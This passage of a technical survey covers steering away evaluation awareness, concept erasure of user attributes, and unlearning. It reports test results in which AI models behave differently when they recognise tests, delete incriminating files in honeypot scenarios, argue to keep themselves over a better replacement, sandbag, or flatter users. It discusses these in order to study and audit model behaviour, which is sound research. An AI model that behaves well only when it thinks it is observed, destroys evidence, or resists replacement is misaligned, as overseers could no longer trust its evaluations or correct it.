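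A base model has never had a grader, so it presumably learned the difference between a test and a conversation from human writing, which contains many exams, benchmarks and trick questions. A developer could change the later training to make evaluation awareness less prominent, but would still start from a network that can tell the two apart.

### Anthropic's tests on Claude

The open-weight models rarely mentioned being tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did so often enough that Anthropic could try to suppress this with steering. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that these mentions became more frequent over training, and that the model rarely behaved harmfully when it made them. The company wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests without saying so, and how it would behave if it didn't recognise them.

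The researchers tried 14 vectors. Ten came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions *features* and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. During training, four of the features had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The other six had labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The remaining four vectors each came from a single pair of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

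The researchers inhibited each vector in turn by steering in the opposite direction at every token. They chose strengths by hand to get the largest effect that left the output coherent, and used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts. As a control, they inhibited ten random features at the same strength as the other features.

The main test was a set of 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that offer the model a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. In one, the model plays a company's assistant that has been passing proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan may soon expose this, but the assistant can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Unsteered, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them. When the researchers inhibited a vector that contrasts testing with conversation, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The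 unsteered answer had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic takes the change as suggestive evidence that the model had recognised the test without saying so.

Over the 100 honeypots, the unsteered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing significantly less. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some vectors, rose to 1–5% for others, and reached 8–9% at the highest. The random features reduced mentions of testing less and produced no misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

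With 100 prompts, each percentage point is one transcript, so a 1% rate for a single vector is weak evidence. The 8–9% rate is also the highest of 14 attempts. But the ten random features produced no misbehaviour in roughly a thousand further transcripts, so chance is a poor explanation for the larger rises.

Steering had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot of the same model. Almost every vector reduced its mentions of testing to zero, and misbehaviour rose more than in the final model, in some cases past the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for part, but not all, of the improvement during training.

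The researchers also steered the model during automated audits, in which another AI model creates a scenario and runs it over many turns. They used 50 scenarios and a lower steering strength, because long exchanges became incoherent at lower strengths. Two vectors, "fake or suspicious content" and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. It still scored no worse for bad behaviour than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

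Steering a feature can change a model's behaviour even if that feature has little effect in normal use, so the researchers also looked at unsteered behaviour. They took ten of the earlier snapshot's answers to each honeypot, excluded those that mentioned testing, and checked whether the four features that had grown in training were more active when the model behaved well. The features were only slightly more active in those cases, and they explained a small part of the variation between answers.

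For Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, Anthropic removed some training material it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, then repeated the experiments with some different vectors and tests. One new vector was the average contrast between many pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The researchers took all the vectors from the middle layer and inhibited them at a strength of 0.25, about the highest they could use before the output became strange.

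Steering again reduced mentions of testing, but in the audits bad behaviour rose only modestly, and steering with random features had a similar but weaker effect. The steered model showed no new or extreme kinds of misbehaviour, only slightly more of the mild kinds seen without steering. Anthropic infers that awareness of being tested affects Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, but notes that the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. The card gives most effect sizes in charts rather than as numbers.

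| Model | Test | Mentions of testing before steering | Bad behaviour after inhibiting awareness vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Honeypots | Over 80% | From 0% to at most 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sabotaging research | 100% | From 0% to a few percent |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Financial crimes | 10% | Stayed at 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sabotaging research; framing somebody for a crime | High | Unchanged |
| Opus 4.5 | Blackmail | High | Slight rise with some vectors |
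| Opus 4.5 | Helping to deceive a user; sycophancy | Few or none | Worse with several vectors, better with some |

The research-sabotage test for Sonnet 4.5 had only 50 prompts, so "a few percent" means one or a few transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time on the same test. That gap is much too large for the steering results to explain, so most of the improvement on this test probably has another cause, unless the vectors left most of the model's awareness of being tested intact.

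Anthropic also checked Opus 4.5 for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. If the model had been hiding knowledge of biology, inhibiting its awareness of being tested might have raised its scores on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work. The scores did not change significantly when the researchers inhibited this awareness or when they inhibited vectors for refusal.

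An outside test of an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 also suggests that how often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how well it recognises tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the snapshot mentioned being tested in 12.7% of the institute's scenarios when it did not reason at length, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when the institute asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, the Opus snapshot was 2–3% more accurate.

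### Steering and self-preservation

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used steering to check a different measurement. They gave 23 models benchmark scores for a current AI system and its proposed replacement. The replacement scored better on average. Each model saw the same scores twice, once playing the current system and once playing the replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model argued for keeping the current system when playing it, but for switching when playing the replacement. Most of the models had a rate above 40%.

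A model that recognised the test might give the fair answer only because it was being tested, which would make the measured rate too low. The researchers therefore suppressed a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model from Nvidia. The rate barely changed, going from 56.7% to 56.2%. Steering towards awareness lowered it to 39.9%. They conclude that they have no evidence that sandbagging distorted the measurement.

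The null result is weaker evidence than it seems because the model showed little visible awareness to suppress. Phrases about being tested appeared in only 0.8% of its outputs before steering and 0.7% afterwards, and they were similarly rare in the models that Heidari and colleagues steered. Heidari and colleagues had also probed the same Nemotron model and found that its last-token activations distinguished tests from ordinary use only in the first few layers, so it may seldom have detected the test. The result tells us little about a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned testing in most of its honeypots.

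The fall to 39.9% also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have given fairer answers because it took the situation for a test, and phrases about testing did rise to 5.2%. But a model that answered at random would score 25%, so steering could also have lowered the rate from 56.7% by making the answers more erratic. Migliarini and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 66.2% to 42.2%, when they compressed the weights of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 4 bits each, which was not intended to change its awareness of being tested. Steering with a random vector of the same strength would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

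In the second steered model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% when awareness was suppressed, but it also fell, to 27.0%, when awareness was encouraged. The unsteered rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so both falls could be chance variation. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered this model's rate to 19.7%, while the rate for the version without extended reasoning rose from 76.6% to 78.7%.

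Outside researchers cannot steer the models for which it is most pressing to know whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had a self-preservation rate of only 12.7%, and phrases about testing appeared in 9.4% of its outputs. The low rate could reflect good behaviour or awareness of the test, but steering the model to investigate this requires access to its activations, which Anthropic does not give to the public.

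### Why bad behaviour rises

Steering that weakens a model's recognition of a test sometimes increases misbehaviour, as in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The natural reading is that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test. If so, the rate of misbehaviour with steering is a better guide than the rate without it to how the model behaves in real use.

Alternatively, the vector may also have weakened something else, such as the model's ability to recognise misuse. The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" is an obvious candidate for this side effect, because it responds to false statements and makes words like "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. A model that is worse at noticing fraud will take part in more of it, whether or not it thinks it is being watched. Anthropic considers a version of this explanation, in which a vector mixes awareness with good conduct, and calls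 it less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seem to encode ethics. That reasoning is convincing for a pair that differs only in the words "fictional" and "real", but less so for a feature that promotes the word "fraud".

Some of the transcripts are evidence against the simplest form of this alternative, that steering stopped the model from recognising harm. In one audit, the model had to train a classifier and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". With the suspicious-content feature inhibited, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. In another, it ran a mining operation that was poisoning villages downstream. It listed the patients and their symptoms but kept prioritising production. The steered model could still describe the harm in both cases, so if steering damaged anything besides the model's awareness of being evaluated, it was the weight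 the model gave to the harm.

The deleted files are harder to interpret. The vector contrasted an AI being tested with an AI talking to a user, but the scenario contained only an automated message with instructions. The steered model cheerfully offered to help with the overnight tasks, then deleted the files without any reasoning about it. Steering may have made the model act like a helpful chat assistant that does whatever comes next on the list. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without much thought, or that steering may have somewhat degraded its reasoning.

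If the masking explanation is right, steering should also matter most where awareness of testing was already high. Sonnet 4.5 roughly fits this pattern. Its misbehaviour rose on the honeypots and the sabotage test but stayed at zero on the financial crimes, where it seldom mentioned testing. Opus 4.5 fits less well. Several vectors made it worse at resisting deception and sycophancy, although it had barely mentioned testing in those cases. Silent awareness could explain that result, but not why random vectors sometimes moved the scores just as far.

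There is also evidence that awareness of a test is linked to other parts of a network's model of people. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic also seemed to make them better at detecting signs of a test. This would make sense if working out what somebody expects and working out that they are testing you draw on some of the same knowledge. If so, inhibiting one is likely to affect the other, though the direction may be hard to predict. Inhibiting several of the awareness vectors made Opus 4.5 more sycophantic.

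Masking probably accounts for part of the rise in Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour, because many different vectors reduced awareness and the random features caused no misbehaviour on the honeypots, but the size of that part is unknown. A useful experiment would be to give the steered model descriptions of fraud and ask whether they describe fraud. If it answered as accurately as before steering, damage to its recognition of misuse would become a much less likely explanation. Until somebody does this, 8–9% should be read as the rate for a network in an artificial state, facing scenarios that its developer invented, and not as the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

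In the audits of Sonnet 4.5, steering settings with fewer mentions of testing tended to have more bad behaviour, and Anthropic notes that mentioning the test might itself restrain the model. Once the model writes "this scenario tests whether I will delete evidence", the deletion and the fact that it is wrong stay in its context for the rest of the answer. Steering might therefore increase bad behaviour by preventing such sentences, with little change to what the network recognises.

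### Why steering cannot remove anything

Steering can only suppress a learned model, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Once the developer stops adding the vector, the network computes as it did before. A developer could make the change more permanent by storing the vector as a constant that one layer always adds, but anyone with the weights could subtract it again. Samanta and colleagues' toy network had a similar weakness, since resetting a single constant restored much of a feature that had disappeared from its output.

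The vector may also miss much of what the network has learned about tests. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness has many dimensions, some tied to mentioning a test and others to recognising one. This would explain why vectors that all reduced mentions of tests had such different effects on behaviour. Layers before the steered one process the prompt as usual, and layers after it can still use other signs of a test, such as an implausibly convenient maintenance window.

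Even a steering vector that perfectly suppressed evaluation awareness would do little to support the audit argument, because it would leave the rest of the network's model of its evaluators in place. A system could still tailor a transit design to its engineers without recognising that anyone was testing it.

Steering even leaves the distinction intact at the layer where it acts. Let $a_1$ be the activations for a test prompt, $a_2$ those for an ordinary prompt, and $c$ the vector that the developer adds to both. Then

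$$(a_1 + c) - (a_2 + c) = a_1 - a_2.$$

Steering makes the activations passed to later layers more like those from real use for both prompts, but leaves the two as far apart as before. A probe at the steered layer would still rank them in the same order and would need only a new threshold to tell them apart equally well. Removing the difference along the steering direction requires projecting that direction out of the activations instead.

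## Erasing facts about the user from activations

To *project out* a direction is to subtract whatever part of the activations lies along it. If $\hat{v}$ is the direction, with length 1, and $a$ is the activations, the result is

$$a' = a - (\hat{v} \cdot a)\,\hat{v}.$$

In the earlier two-number example, a recipe request gave (4, 7) with the real-user phrase and (1, 3) with the evaluator phrase, and the steering direction was (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out that direction turns both points into (−0.8, 0.6), so no probe at that layer could distinguish them. This is the simplest case of *concept erasure*, transforming activations so that a chosen class of probes cannot recover a concept from them.

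Researchers developed erasure largely for attributes such as gender, which makes a chatbot's user model a natural place to apply it.

### Reading and changing the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta. To get conversations with known kinds of user, they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each of the 13,900 conversations and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of that sentence.

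They then tried to change the network's estimate by using a probe's weights as a steering vector in layers 20 to 29. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. They steered the network towards two contrasting kinds of user and had GPT-4 judge which answer was for which user. They repeated this with *control probes*, trained at the end of the user's last message, just before the network answers.

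| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probe | Successful changes with reading probe | Successful changes with control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

Guessing would succeed about half the time, so the steering clearly worked. Some of the changes would be hard for a user to notice. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the model claimed there were no direct flights.

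The control probes were slightly worse at reading the attributes but better at changing the answers. The direction that best reveals an attribute may therefore differ from the one that most affects the output, so erasing only the first could leave the second in place.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that synthetic users of this kind convey their attributes mostly through stereotypes, so the data can't be used to distinguish what a user has said about herself from what the network infers. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, the user gave an introduction that either stated an attribute or did not, then asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypical of a group. They trained the probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for users who had given no information.

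The probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of users as Asian when the topics were stereotypically Asian, compared with 7.4% when they were neutral. When a user asked directly about such guesses, the three networks tested named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

The researchers could correct a wrong guess by steering towards the group that the user had stated. That group then became the network's most probable description of the user in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information", but this mostly failed. Answers to indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user's culture, mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before steering. Perhaps the "no information" vector represented the start of a conversation, since the examples used to make it were only greetings. Steering also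 leaves the differences between users intact at the layer where it is applied.

### From repeated projection to LEACE

Projecting out the right directions removes those differences. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction it uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. This method is called *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. One round is seldom enough because several directions can each partly reveal the attribute. For instance, one direction might reflect a user's age through their vocabulary and another through their choice of topic.

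Each round of INLP also deletes information that other computations may need. In one experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, 20 rounds aimed at 18 parts of speech deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses a single projection to remove the difference between the two groups' mean activations. In tests on word embeddings, which represent single words as lists of numbers, it removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other words less.

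Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the means matter. Let $X$ be the activations, which vary from one conversation to the next, and $Z$ the attribute. For an attribute with two values, an *affine predictor* computes a score $b + w \cdot X$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A loss $\ell$ measures how bad a score is. It is *convex* if the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses, which is true of squared error and of the log loss that usually trains probes. The theorem is that no affine predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, under any convex loss, exactly when

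$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every value } z.$$

A linear predictor can do no better than a constant exactly when every group of users has the same mean activation. Belrose and colleagues call this condition *linear guardedness*. Suppose we replace each user's score with the average score of their group. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss. If the groups have equal mean activations, they also have equal average scores, so the new predictor is a constant that does at least as well as the original. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting the constant score slightly towards the difference lowers the log loss.

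Many edits would make the means equal, including one that sets all activations to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

- $x$ is the activations for one input and $r(x)$ is the edited version.
- $\mu$ is the mean of the activations over the examples used to fit the eraser.
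- $W$ is the *whitening* matrix, $(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. After whitening, the activations vary equally in every direction in which they vary at all.
- $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariance of each component of the activations with the attribute.
- $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which is the part of the whitened activations that correlates with the attribute.
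- The sign $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists even when the ordinary one does not. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening.

The formula centres the activations, whitens them, picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. Erasing the 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations this way removed 17 dimensions.

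### A worked example

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the edit with four points, which can stand for four equally common kinds of user. The first activation, $x_1$, is +1 for formal writing and −1 for informal. $Z$ is +1 for an adult and −1 for a child, independently of style. The second activation is $x_2 = x_1 + Z$. The mean activations are then (0, 1) for adults and (0, −1) for children, so a linear probe can predict $Z$ better than a constant can.

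All the overall means are zero. The covariances are

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a two-valued attribute and an invertible covariance matrix, the LEACE formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - s\,\frac{s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mu)}{s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}s}.$$

Here $s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$ is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so LEACE subtracts $x_2 - x_1$ from the second activation and leaves the first unchanged.

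| User | Original | Second activation deleted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, formal | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Child, formal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Adult, informal | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Child, informal | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

An ordinary projection along the difference in means would delete the second activation, causing a mean squared change of 2. LEACE causes a change of 1, because it uses the information about writing style in the first activation to restore part of the second. Both edits make adults and children identical in the activations.

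### What equal means leave behind

That example is a favorable case, because no probe can find anything about age afterward. Now let both activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the attribute be their product. The attribute might be whether a user lives abroad, where $x_1$ is +1 for British spelling and −1 for American, and $x_2$ is +1 for prices in pounds and −1 for dollars. Opposite signs, which give a product of −1, suggest that the user lives abroad.

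The users at home are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those abroad are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE changes nothing. But the attribute can still be read perfectly by multiplying the two coordinates, which gives 1 for users at home and −1 for those abroad.

Even a linear rule does better than chance. A rule that calls a user "at home" if $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is above zero is right for three of the four kinds of user, or 75%, and wrong only for the American at home. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. When the same score is used to predict +1 or −1, its mean squared error is 4, all of it from that American, whereas always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

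The guarantee also holds only for the examples used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained to the optimum on those examples must output a constant, so its failure on them is not evidence that the erasure works on other examples.

The main result of He and colleagues concerns attributes associated with information the network needs for its task. They worked with embeddings of medical images and faces. In one case, the task was to detect a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. After LEACE, an attacker who ignored the diagnosis predicted the tube less accurately than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone. However, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable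 for linear erasure, because if the task and the attribute are associated, no edit can make the mean embeddings of patients with and without the tube equal both overall and within each diagnosis while preserving a linear signal for the task.

An experiment by Belrose and colleagues may show the same thing in text. They erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women in each profession, and the average gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap returned to 0.158. Gender was linearly guarded over the whole set of biographies, but a linear classifier still treated men and women in the same profession differently.

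### Erasing race, gender and age in chatbots

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited networks that were screening job candidates. The attributes are the same kind as those in a model of the user, though here they belong to a third person. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, the networks favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points despite instructions to avoid bias.

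The researchers found directions for race and gender from synthetic examples. At every layer and every token, they moved the activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\left(v \cdot u_d - b_d\right)u_d,$$

where $v$ is the activations, $u_d$ is the direction for race or gender and $b_d$ is the midpoint. Setting the component to zero instead left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, the gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in all cases and usually below 1. This held even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions came from examples that signalled race in other ways. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

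Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, and they acknowledge that the concepts may remain in the activations. One reason to expect this is that they divided each component of the difference in means by its spread before using the result as the direction to project out. Projecting out this rescaled direction does not generally make the means equal, so a linear probe could probably still have detected race in the edited activations.

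In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) study something closer to the user model. They wrote matched conversations in which the user either hinted at who they were, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, or made neutral remarks, and then asked for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations in all five networks tested, but hints that the user was white did not shift them in any. In three of the networks, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they then subtracted $\alpha$ times the activations' component along a direction for race, gender or age.

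When the conversation also hinted at age, erasing race in Qwen3-8B at $\alpha = 5$ reduced the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the user's race by 0.128, or about two films in every three lists. Erasing a random direction changed the share by 0.001. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.8 points at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.6 points at $\alpha = 1$.

The edits were less reliable at leaving other attributes unchanged. Across 18 combinations of network, erased attribute and accompanying attribute, films linked to the erased attribute became significantly rarer in seven, and films linked to the accompanying attribute stayed about as common in only three of those seven. The best case was Mistral-7B, where erasing gender cut gender-linked films by 0.169 and changed race-linked ones by 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, erasing race also removed many age-linked films.

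The strongest of these edits reverse and enlarge the component rather than erasing it. A strength of 1 deletes the component, but a strength of 5 multiplies it by 1 − 5 = −4, so a probe could read it easily. Yan and colleagues did not test this, and they leave LEACE for later work. They also caution that a hint about a user's identity introduces a topic. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get different films because the network continues the topic, without having estimated the user's race.

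Erasure may also harm users who state facts about themselves. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on what users stated, yet the probes also responded to stereotypes. This suggests that stated and inferred attributes share directions. If so, an eraser that stops a network from inferring a child's age would also stop it from using that information when a user says she is twelve.

### Later layers, other copies and unchanged weights

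Erasing a fact about the user from activations at one layer leaves the evidence for it in the prompt, so later layers can infer it again. Suppose a user writes, "My teacher says I have to finish this before recess," and a developer erases age from the last token's activations at layer 20. At layer 21, an attention head can copy the clue from the activations at "recess" back to the last token. Erasing age from every token at layer 20 would block this route. But the network still represents teachers and recess, which it needs to understand the sentence, and later layers can combine them into a new estimate of the user's age.

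The developer could also erase age at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this *concept scrubbing* and found that the order of fitting the erasers matters. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited network may fail when they run together. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted the erasers one layer at a time, using activations already edited at the earlier layers.

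Their test erased parts of speech, which a network needs for nearly every word, and the damage was severe. LLaMA 13B's loss rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.66. The loss of EleutherAI's Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a program would get by predicting from word frequencies alone. A user's age matters to far fewer words, and the small losses that Karvonen and Marks measured after editing every layer suggest that erasing it would do much less damage.

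Even when an attribute is erased at every layer, a layer can still recompute it internally. In the spelling and currency example, a layer could receive activations with equal means, multiply the two numbers, and use the product before the next eraser acts. It is unknown how often networks do this with user attributes. No published experiment appears to erase an attribute at one layer and measure how quickly it returns.

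LEACE also needs a label for each set of activations it learns from. Belrose and colleagues could label parts of speech by running an automatic tagger over every word. Karvonen and Marks note that such labels often don't exist for other concepts in a chatbot, since nobody can mark the exact tokens at which a network represents race.

Like steering, erasure leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the network can run it without the eraser. Even if a developer merged the eraser into the neighbouring weights, the layers that estimate the user's age would remain, and further training could make their estimate available to later layers again. Belrose and colleagues suggest scrubbing a network during training, but they do not know whether the network would then learn to store the attribute in a non-linear form.

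### Non-linear erasure and its cost

*Non-linear erasure* aims to stop probes from recovering an attribute even when they can multiply activations or combine them in other non-linear ways. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) lists INLP and LEACE among the methods that leave attributes recoverable by such probes, and describes earlier attempts to train against these probes as often incomplete and unstable.

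*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP by training a neural network as the probe. It uses the probe's gradients, which show how each activation affects its prediction, to move the activations to where the probe can no longer tell the groups apart. A probe of a different design might still succeed. Belrose and colleagues mention the same weakness in methods based on kernels, which are functions that measure similarity between inputs. Erasers fitted with one kernel work poorly against probes that use another. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can defeat every probe and leave the rest of the information intact. In the worst case, the activations could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

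*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes a method that trains an encoder to make a version of the activations that is statistically independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original activations from that version and the attribute. If the independence is exact, no probe of any kind can recover the attribute from the encoded version. But training only approximates independence, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which proposes its own method, describes the general problem as largely open.

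The spelling and currency example shows that complete erasure can also remove useful information. To hide from every probe whether the user lives abroad, an edit that keeps the spelling must delete the currency entirely, because the two together reveal the attribute. LEACE would have kept both and hidden nothing. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures this trade-off by erasing gradually and tracking how much useful information survives at each step. Its method lost less on more capable models, whose representations keep different properties further apart. That is encouraging for large networks, but an eraser still cannot remove an attribute while keeping all the facts that jointly determine it.

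### Which human models erasure suits

Erasure suits a company that wants its chatbot to stop acting on a guess about the user's gender. The attribute has a name and a few values, developers can label conversations with it, and few answers should depend on it. A linear edit at every layer will probably suppress most of the effect with modest side effects, and the company can check by changing the clues to the user's gender and comparing the answers. It would have to repeat the work for each attribute. Chen and colleagues used between 2,400 and 4,500 labelled conversations for each of the four attributes they studied, and a full user model also includes politics, mood, native language and anything else the network estimates about the user.

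A model of an evaluator is harder to erase, because graders' approval correlates with quality. Suppose the attribute is whether an engineer would approve a transit design, and the task is to judge whether the design is sound. By the theorem of He and colleagues, equalising the means over all designs either destroys the network's linear signal for soundness or leaves the engineer's approval readable among equally sound designs. The audit argument supports the opposite edit, which would keep information about which designs are sound but remove information about which equally sound designs the engineer would prefer.

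He and colleagues have an eraser of this form, TC-LEACE, which equalises the means within each value of the task label. On the X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was about as low. Nobody seems to have applied it to a grader, which would require soundness labels that do not come from the grader. Those labels are hard to get for the same reason that a forget set of her mistakes is hard to write.

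The method does not fit theory of mind, because an eraser needs an attribute with a value for each text, and the ability to infer beliefs has no such value. A developer could label each story by whether Bob can see what Carla does and erase that attribute, but the network would lose only one fact about one kind of story. Belief tracking in Llama-3-70B-Instruct relied on a chain of markers and lookbacks across many layers. Equalising the means of any one marker would not change the weights that produce the markers.

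## Unlearning and targeted fine-tuning

Steering and erasure edit activations and leave alone the weights that produce them. *Unlearning* changes the weights through further training, so anyone who copies the network copies the edit too. Xu, Du and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning* (2026), write the usual objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right],$$

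where $\theta$ is the weights, $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $F$ and $R$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Because of the minus sign, the training program lowers the total by raising the loss on the forget set. Most methods keep something like the second term and differ in the first.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training makes the right answer more likely. *Gradient ascent* flips the sign of the usual loss, as *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes it, and makes the right answer less likely. The loss to minimise is

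$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.

This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. The network's last layer scores every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right word has probability $p$, one step of ordinary training raises its score in proportion to $1 - p$, so the changes shrink as the network learns. Gradient ascent lowers the score in the same proportion. The factor $1 - p$ is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, and 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore changes the score most when the network has already unlearned the answer, and it keeps changing weights that other knowledge also depends on. Typically, the network stops producing sensible text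 about anything, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) calls catastrophic collapse. A retain term and early stopping help, but the developer then has to guess when to stop.

Theory of mind adds a different problem, because a network could reach a low loss by using the ability that the training is meant to remove. In the story where Sally moves Anne's fork from the kitchen to the bedroom, the program would lower the probability of "kitchen" as the place where Anne will look. A network that no longer tracked beliefs would answer "bedroom", but so could a network that worked out what Anne believes and then gave a different answer. Adding a third room to the stories would help to distinguish the two networks, because one that merely avoids the right answer need not favor the room where the fork is.

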